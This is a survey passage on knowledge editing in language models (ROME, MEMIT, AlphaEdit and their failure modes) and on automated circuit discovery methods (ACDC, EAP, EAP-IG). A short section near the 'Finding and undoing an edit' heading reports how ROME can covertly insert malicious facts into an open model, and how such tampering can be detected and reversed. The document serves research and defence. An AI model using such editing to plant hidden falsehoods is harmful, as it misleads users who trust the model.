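Researchers had also been scoring answers to direct questions too generously. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the wrong answers, compared with success rates of about 96% in earlier evaluations.

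Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the researcher gives the model the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. For example, the answer to one QAEdit question, about whom the photographer Grete Stern married, is Horacio Coppola. Suppose that name takes four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong. Under teacher forcing, the model still receives the correct first token before predicting the second. If it gets the other three right, it scores 75%. Without teacher forcing, the model would have to continue from its own wrong token and would probably name someone else.

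The older tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid any errors that came after it. Yang and colleagues let the model stop on its own and had another language model judge the whole answer. To check whether QAEdit was just harder, they also ran both kinds of test on the older benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of successful edits.

| Benchmark | All methods, old test | All methods, free answers | ROME in Llama 3, old test | ROME in Llama 3, free answers |
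|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 99.9 | 87.7 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 98.7 | 69.1 |

The scores fell sharply on all three benchmarks, so changing the test matters much more than changing the questions. Two newer methods, GRACE and WISE, lower the averages, mainly because models edited with them gave the right answer and then continued with false information. ROME did better than the averages suggest, but it still failed to correct almost a third of Llama 3's mistakes on QAEdit. These were single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

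### How one edit can ruin a model

A single ROME edit sometimes causes a model to collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports such cases in all three models it tested, using perplexity as a warning sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one. The paper counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000.

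Gupta and colleagues had traced these failures to a mismatch in ROME's released code. In a sequence of edits, one such edit wrecks the model whenever it comes up. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same mismatch independently and explained why it matters only for certain subjects. The code divides the weight change by

(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ kᵘ

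Here k̄ is the subject's key averaged over random prefixes, and kᵘ is its key with no prefix. The two are usually similar, and the product in the denominator is well above zero. In GPT-2 XL, the product's average size was 9.60 in normal cases but 0.04 in cases that caused collapse. The numerator was about twice as large as usual in those cases, so the change to the weights was roughly 500 times larger than usual. Perplexity rose from 69 to as much as 26,085.

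In almost all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these two models its activations are quite different from those at later positions. Without a prefix, the subject's key is therefore unusual and nearly unrelated to the average k̄ after weighting by C⁻¹. Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a special token at the start of every text, but they also collapsed when the researchers removed that token.

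In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on new examples in GPT-2 XL. Editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" multiplied its perplexity by 50. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name takes several tokens, caused no such damage, and neither did one about Germany in "The capital of Germany is", where the subject comes later.

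Using k̄ throughout kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity at about 71, but only 5.19% of the edits worked in the cases where the model had previously collapsed. The edit is now tied to the key the subject has in the middle of a text, while the test prompt still starts with the subject and produces the unusual key. Yang and colleagues therefore added a random prefix to the test prompts as well, which raised efficacy to 100% but generalisation only to 16.88%. Using k̄ protects the model, but someone who begins a question with the subject's name may still get the old answer.

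### Hundreds of edits in a row

Long sequences of edits can ruin a model even when no single edit would, because each edit slightly changes the layer's output for other keys and the changes add up. AlphaEdit, a popular remedy that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to keep edits out of the directions that existing knowledge uses.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, write out the problem as follows. Let Δ be the change to the weights, K₁ the keys of the new facts, E the gap between the outputs those keys should produce and the ones they produce now, K_p the keys of earlier edits, and K₀ keys sampled from ordinary text. A standard editor for long sequences looks for

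minimise ‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

AlphaEdit replaces the last penalty with a projection matrix P:

minimise ‖ΔPK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

AlphaEdit then adds ΔP to the weights. To build P, it finds the directions in which the keys in K₀ vary most, meaning the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues above a threshold. P removes those directions and keeps the rest. If a key k lies entirely in the removed directions, Pk = 0 and the edit can't change the output for that key.

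The 2×2 example used for ROME shows that the projection protects common knowledge completely but puts all the disturbance on the rest. The common key (1, 0) had weight 4, the rare key (0, 1) had weight 1, and the edit had to change the output for (1, 1) by (2, 0). With a threshold of 2, P keeps only the rare key's direction. Ignoring λ, the common key's output doesn't move and the rare key's moves by the full 2, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 under ROME.

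In practice, the projection seems to have little effect. In Llama 3, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix. Switching off the projection hardly changed the scores, but changing λ, which limits the size of the edit, changed them a great deal. Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions improved specificity, but fewer edits worked.

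In the *FisherEdit* tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit's efficacy over a long sequence of CounterFact edits was 99.8%, compared with 48.0% for MEMIT. This improvement probably comes from limiting the size of the edits rather than from AlphaEdit's projection. FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It did slightly better than AlphaEdit on the same tests (an average of 88.8 against 87.7).

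### What the edits damage

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the damage in the weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part takes the input's component along one direction vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ and writes the result along one output direction uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ dominate.

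In experiments on Llama 3's MLP matrices, keeping only the dominant components, which together made up at most 5% of the sum of the singular values σᵢ, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes of equal size did far more harm in the dominant directions than elsewhere. The researchers then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. Over the same 20 rounds, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they had started.

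The timing is only a correlation, but the random changes and the results of the fix, REVIVE, are separate reasons to think that disturbing these directions causes harm. REVIVE takes the update from any editing method and deletes every part that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. With REVIVE, MEMIT's efficacy on zsRE was 83.45% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, whereas MEMIT alone deteriorated rapidly. AlphaEdit's projection does almost nothing, but that isn't evidence against REVIVE, because AlphaEdit protects directions in the activations and REVIVE protects directions in the weights.

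*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers another account, based on how a model arranges related things. The researchers arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different rings and trained a two-layer transformer on facts that each named a neighbour one to four steps away in one ring. The model learned these facts well, and plots of its internal representations of the entities also showed rings.

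The facts in such a world depend on one another, so if entity 7 gets a new neighbour, many other facts should change as well. ROME changed the one fact and distorted the whole ring. Accuracy on a ring that the edit wasn't supposed to affect fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one step from the old one, and by 67 points when it was two steps away. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

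To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of distances. R was about fifteen times as large for four-step edits as for one-step edits, and it predicted the loss of accuracy closely (r² = 0.905). These losses are probably much larger than those in a real language model, because a two-layer model has little capacity to absorb an edit. The same pattern appeared more weakly in Llama 3, whose representations of the months form a ring. Thirty-six false edits about the order of the months distorted the ring and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. Both effects grew as the false answers got further from the true ones.

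### Collapse that edit scores don't detect

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (September 2026), Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to two 7-billion-parameter models and tested both the edits and the models' general ability. The test of general ability was MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. Unedited Qwen2.5 scored 0.6275.

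| Model and method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 0.6050 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 0.2750 |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 0.2425 |

In the last two rows, the model's answers had become no better than guesses, yet measured edit success stayed at 1.00 and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal. A researcher who used only these standard measures would have missed the collapse. High edit scores for AlphaEdit elsewhere, including those in *FisherEdit*, can't alone rule out this kind of collapse.

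Anand used the methods' published settings, except that he estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. Earlier work on MEMIT suggests that a rough estimate is usually enough, so the smaller sample probably didn't cause the damage. It's also unclear why MEMIT ruined one model and not the other.

The main experiment looked for subtler damage in models that could still do the exam. Many deployed systems retrieve documents and give them to the model, which has to decide whether to believe them. For 174 facts that Qwen2.5 knew well and that no edit had touched, Anand added a passage to the prompt and measured

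M = log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others contradicted it with a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim that appealed to an authority. If a model weighs evidence well, M should differ greatly across these cases.

After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the spread of this measure for plain false claims shrank to 62% of its original size. A cautious form of fine-tuning shrank it to 64% without changing the MMLU score, while random weight changes of about the same size as the fine-tuning's left it at 98%. General damage doesn't explain the result either, because the model's confidence was less misleading after random changes severe enough to cut MMLU to 0.3725 than after either editing method.

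In a test with retrieved documents, accuracy on the unedited facts fell from 59.2% to 45.4% with MEMIT and to 47.1% with fine-tuning. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. But the edits made the model worse at using what it retrieved, which is a bad result for anyone who hopes to combine weight editing with retrieval.

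### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which creates new ways for an edit to fail. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six editing methods on Vision-R1, which reasons about images and text. One edit was meant to make the model identify the building in a photograph as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit looked nearly perfect. When the model generated text freely, it correctly identified the building as the central library of Mexico's national university, noted the conflict with the edit and rejected the edited answer.

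Other edits disrupted the model's reasoning. Vision-R1 normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but it never did so after ordinary fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning or WISE. When the new fact was in the prompt instead, it kept the format 85.5% of the time, but its reasoning often contradicted the fact. Another test kept the question but used a different photo of the same subject. When the photo was compatible with the new fact, 57.2% of answers both gave the fact and relied on it in the reasoning, but this fell to 10.8% when the photo contradicted the fact.

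Huang and colleagues' own method retrieves the new fact as text. It also trains the model once, rather than for each edit, to judge when to trust such facts over the image. The method reached 96.9% on the conflicting cases. The study didn't include ROME or MEMIT, and a text-only model has no photograph to contradict an edit, so the results may not carry over directly. But a text-only model that recalls related facts while reasoning could also find contradictions, since ripple effects leave many of them.

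### Finding and undoing an edit

An inserted fact also looks different inside the model. Benz and colleagues ran the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" through GPT-2 XL and converted the residual stream to token scores at each of the 48 layers. In the unedited model, a token linked to South Africa first reached the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. This is only one example, but it fits the suggestion that ROME inserts a "loud" fact instead of changing the stored one.

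An edit's side effects could help reveal tampering, such as when someone downloads an open model, edits in a falsehood and publishes the result. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that ROME inserted malicious facts into Llama 3 with 99.1% success. They describe such edits as hard to notice because the model's general abilities largely survive, but ROME scored only 41.7% for leaving other facts unchanged.

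Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, showed that the weights alone can reveal a rank-one edit. An edit has to be strong to change the answer, so they expected it to appear among the largest components of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). Deleting that component restored the model's original next word for 87% of the edited prompts, and deleting the top eleven restored it for 94%.

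The method requires neither the original matrix nor information about what the edit concerned. It works because ROME adds its change to the old weights, so the sum still contains them. In newer models the edit is spread over several parts, and the best results were 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5.

Deleting the top 15 of about 4,000 directions in the edited matrix didn't lower Llama 3's scores on six general tests. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that general abilities depend on the dominant directions, but most likely 15 directions in one matrix are too few to matter.

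Youssef and colleagues also trained one layer of the model on 600 edited matrices to output the object an edit had inserted, such as "Germany" in the example above. On new edits, the trained layer was right 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5, and it did almost as well on kinds of relation it had not seen in training. Telling whether a matrix has been edited at all is less certain. To test this, they deleted between 0 and 15 dominant parts of a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. In Llama 3 the average was 1.84 for edited matrices and 1.36 for unedited ones, a difference that may be too small to show whether a particular matrix was edited.

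## Automated circuit search and tests of its results, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the Mary and John sentence through a long series of patching experiments, each chosen by hand. From 2023, researchers automated this search, which made it practical to extract dozens of circuits and compare them. These comparisons showed that one behaviour can have many different circuits that pass the usual tests. An extracted circuit is therefore better evidence that its components matter than that the model produces the behaviour in exactly one way.

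### Deleting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the manual work of finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that show it, and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads and MLP layers. Finally, they repeatedly patch activations to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step. A person still has to work out what the remaining components do.

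ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the components, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. As in other patching experiments, each clean prompt comes with a corrupted one that lacks the property under study. The algorithm then works backwards:

1. Start with the whole graph, at the output node.
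2. Pick an edge into the current node and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Whatever the same component sends along its other edges stays as it was.
3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the intact model.
4. If the replacement increased that distance by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good, so that it carries the corrupted value in all later tests. Otherwise, restore it.
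5. After testing every edge into the node, move back to the next node, and continue until the input.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions. If G is the whole model and H is what remains of the graph, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that is less faithful to the model.

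Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already explained by hand. In one, called Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the manual work had also found, and recovered all five component types in the manual circuit. For IOI, the Mary and John task, the paper shows an ACDC circuit containing only heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

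ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. Two of the test models were tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their correct circuits were known. ACDC found both circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros, but did poorly when it patched in values from corrupted prompts. On IOI it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence, while on a task about Python documentation it did well with the task's own metric. In one case, even the order in which it visited the edges changed the result.

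This sensitivity to order is expected because ACDC never revisits a deletion. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can delete the first one it tests without losing the answer, but must then keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different circuit.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by using gradients to estimate each patch's effect.

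Let e be the value an edge carries and L the metric, such as the logit difference. For a small change in e, the change in L is roughly the gradient times the change. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this approximation to the whole step from the clean value to the corrupted one:

L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

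with the gradient taken at the clean value. One run on each prompt supplies all the values, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the cost no longer depends on the number of edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keeps the top k.

On two of three tasks, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC did. This is odd, because EAP's estimates were poor. In the small model used for the Python task, where Syed and colleagues could patch every edge, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the metric followed a curve between the clean and patched values, so EAP's straight-line estimate from the clean end overshot the true effect. Perhaps a rough estimate is enough to rank edges. Matching a manual circuit may also not be a very demanding test, since Syed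 and colleagues point out that those circuits are imperfect. The paper recommends using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the Python task.

EAP fails completely when the gradient is zero, which is always the case with KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using other metrics.

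A gradient can also vanish because a component has saturated. Suppose an edge carries a single number, and the metric equals that number up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the edge matters a lot. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a repair called EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues had used to score knowledge neurons. *EAP-GP* (2025) describes the idea as averaging the gradient along a straight path between the clean and corrupted values. With m steps, the score is

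(e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ × (1/m) Σⱼ ∂L/∂e at x_corrupted + (j/m)(x_clean − x_corrupted)

where x is the value that moves along the path and j runs from 1 to m. With one step, the only point is the clean value, and the method is the same as EAP. With five steps, the points in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still wrong, but the method no longer misses the edge.

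*Have Faith in Faithfulness* found something similar in real models. EAP-IG's scores didn't accurately estimate the patching effects, but the circuits built from them were highly faithful. Two steps were too few on Greater-Than, but any larger number gave similar results on all three tasks tested. The paper uses five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP, though it still needs little compute.

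### Which method works best

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares search methods on common tasks. It scores circuits higher when they preserve the model's performance with fewer components. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG that blends the two prompts at the model's input, has the best average result, and that other gradient methods are competitive with it.

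A method that does well on average can still do poorly on a particular task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task in Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges in these models to reach even half of the model's accuracy. One likely reason is that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, although an edge is useless if the circuit leaves out the edges that feed it. The highest-scoring edges therefore may not connect into a working route from input to output.

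Newer methods, such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, learn which edges to keep. They give every edge an adjustable switch and train all the switches together by gradient descent, favouring circuits that preserve the behaviour with few edges.

### Faithfulness depends on the replacement values

A faithfulness score always depends on what researchers substitute for the parts outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* made this point in 2024, and later experiments suggest how large the effect can be.

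Bayat Makou and colleagues built their circuits using replacement values from corrupted prompts, then tested them with other replacement values. Average accuracy fell to between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, depending on the model, and to near chance under zero ablation in the larger models. The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI at a fixed threshold and got circuits averaging 353 edges with values from other prompts and 2,195 with zeros.

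The difference arises partly because values from a matched corrupted prompt preserve the information that the input is an English sentence about someone giving something away. Zeros remove this shared information too, so the circuit has to do more of the computation. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report which replacement values they used.

### The IOI circuit on its worst inputs

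A circuit can match its model well on average and still fail badly on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by comparing the predictions of circuits and models on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. In one version of the test, any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted prompt. In the other, the two prompts differed only in the details the task depends on, as in the original datasets. The table shows the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

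| Circuit and pairing | Average | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, any pairing | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-Than, any pairing | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives tokens a probability about 1.8 times lower than the model does, as a geometric average weighted by the model's probabilities. At 8.83, the probability is nearly 7,000 times lower.

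Some of the failures with free pairing are weak evidence against the original claim. In the worst one, the model answered "Tiffany" and the circuit answered "them", but Wang and colleagues were only trying to explain the choice between two names. But the circuit also failed at its own task when the prompts matched. In one ordinary sentence, Jacob gives a necklace after spending time with Stephen. The model completed it with "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favored "Jacob".

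Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, though they didn't identify any. The dataset contains just eight objects, so it may miss other failures. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. With matched prompts, its top answers were valid numbers even in the ten worst cases.

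### When the circuit does better than the model

Wang and colleagues had already found that repeating "Mary" makes GPT-2 small more likely to answer "John", but they hadn't run the circuit on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink away, then added a second sentence about Mary. The table gives the logit differences. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal is 1.

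| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

By the three-step algorithm, the circuit should fail when both names repeat. Instead, it did better than the model it is supposed to explain.

The test procedure was the cause. In the whole model, the heads that detect repetition respond to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 therefore divides its attention about equally between the two, which makes the signal about which name to avoid less clear. But Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by position as well as by head, and included the repetition detectors only at the second "John". The test therefore replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which removes the evidence that "Mary" was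 repeated and makes the right answer easier to find.

Nainani and colleagues repaired the circuit by restoring the connections from the later mentions of "Mary". For two mentions, they added 10 edges to the original 110, and the repaired circuit reached 77% of the model's logit difference. For three mentions, they added 20 edges and it reached 79%. Neither repair needed new heads, and in a new search with path patching, the original 26 heads were still the important ones.

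The original work identified the right heads for a wider range of sentences than it studied, but its account of how they work together was too narrow. Some of the remaining behaviour depends on word order. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attends mostly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the repaired circuit do better when that name is Mary.

### One circuit can combine two mechanisms

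A search algorithm returns one circuit for a set of prompts, even if the model handles those prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other, entity binding, asks which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by its logit difference, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything patched from the other prompt and 1 is the whole model. These are the scores for EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.1, each containing 5% of the edges:

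| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture could have taken the circuit for a single mechanism.

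Even within a single task, different prompts may use different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote versions of four tasks that differed in wording, length or subject matter, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. The two circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, just 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. A one-way result is ambiguous because one circuit might contain the other. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by how strongly each edge contributes on each prompt, then searching for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

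### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should output the target, as an induction head would. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common in the models' training text, and added a control set that mixed the bands.

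They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each of these five sets, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number of edges in at least one of them.

In every model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable; in the largest model, the overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words. At first, these results suggested that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

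To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges that ACDC had found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the same band

The accuracy gain from the added edges on other bands ranged from 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the gains were 0.733 and 0.756. This ratio should be low if the edges did something specific to rare words. About nine in ten of the edges were also unstable within a band, appearing in only one of the three samples.

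The edges common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model with more than 70 million parameters. This larger set included the previous-token heads and induction heads of the known copying mechanism, and nearly all of these heads appeared in all five conditions.

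The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, at the best layer, the output then followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

These results make separate mechanisms for rare and common words unlikely, though they can't exclude small differences. Edges still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models barely worked under zero ablation, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model was only 66%. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge for all positions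 in the text at once, so it would miss two bands using the same edge at different positions.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits for different bands had different edges, but transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger in this study, which suggests that pattern is specific to the copying task.

### How the scoring method hid the problem

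Researchers often score a circuit by its components instead of its edges. In this source-level test, a head with even one outgoing edge in the circuit sends its normal output along all its edges. In an edge-level test, the head sends its normal output only along the edges in the circuit and corrupted output along the others.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used both tests to score the edges common to all conditions. Accuracy was higher on the source-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. An incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect on this test because it restores most of what the search left out. The manual IOI circuit's 87% score had the same weakness, because it also came from replacing whole heads.

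### A case with two real mechanisms

The method found no different mechanisms in the copying task, but it might have been unable to detect them. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task that required two mechanisms. Each prompt began with one of two cue words. After the first cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt. After the second, it had to ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a table it had memorised in training.

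Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLP layers above the first layer had the opposite effect. This confirmed, without a circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components. The researchers then ran ACDC on those six models.

| Comparison | Same rule | Different rules |
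|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy on new prompts | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%, compared with at least 81% between frequency bands. So the method can detect mechanisms this distinct. It's less clear whether it would detect a partial separation in a model trained on ordinary text, where the two routes might share many components.

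### Faithful circuits with almost nothing in common

In the copying experiments, the circuits differed because the prompts did. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues searched for different circuits on purpose. They used DiscoGP to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The quantity they minimised was

loss = L(fidelity) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λ꜀ L(completeness) + λₒ L(overlap)

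The first two terms reward accuracy and small size. The completeness term rewards a circuit if the model fails without it. The overlap term penalises edges that belong to earlier circuits. The circuits also had to work with every other edge set to zero, a stricter condition than ACDC's. Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.

The search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Other tasks gave similar results.

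Older methods were unstable too. ACDC found a different IOI circuit when it visited the heads within a layer in a different order, and EAP found a different one when only the names in the prompts changed. Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible circuits. There are so many ways to choose a thousand edges from 32,000 that, if each edge contributes a little to the answer, many of the choices will add up to nearly the same total.

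The accuracy test is also easy to pass, since a circuit only has to score "Mary" above "John". The smallest circuit found has only three edges, but by itself it was right 86.7% of the time. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of words they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should attend to all positions equally. It would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which is enough to put "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task in a way that the whole model normally doesn't, since in the whole model the same head mostly lowers the score of "Mary".

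A stricter objective makes the circuits more alike. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. The looser objective therefore explains some of the variety, but the circuits still differed under the stricter one.

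### Not unique, but not necessarily wrong

The copying experiments support the claim that a behaviour has no unique circuit, but they count against the claim that researchers haven't found a mechanism. Every circuit beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. The core shared by most conditions performed the task and contained the heads that earlier work on induction had predicted. The connections that the search algorithm kept varied, but the main steps of the mechanism stayed the same. Similarly, the IOI circuit needed new edges for repeated names but no new heads.

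The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues regard them as meaningful, causally relevant mechanisms that coexist when the model runs normally. But a set of edges that can do a task alone doesn't necessarily do it in the intact model. Makelov and colleagues had found the same problem with patches that activate normally unused pathways.

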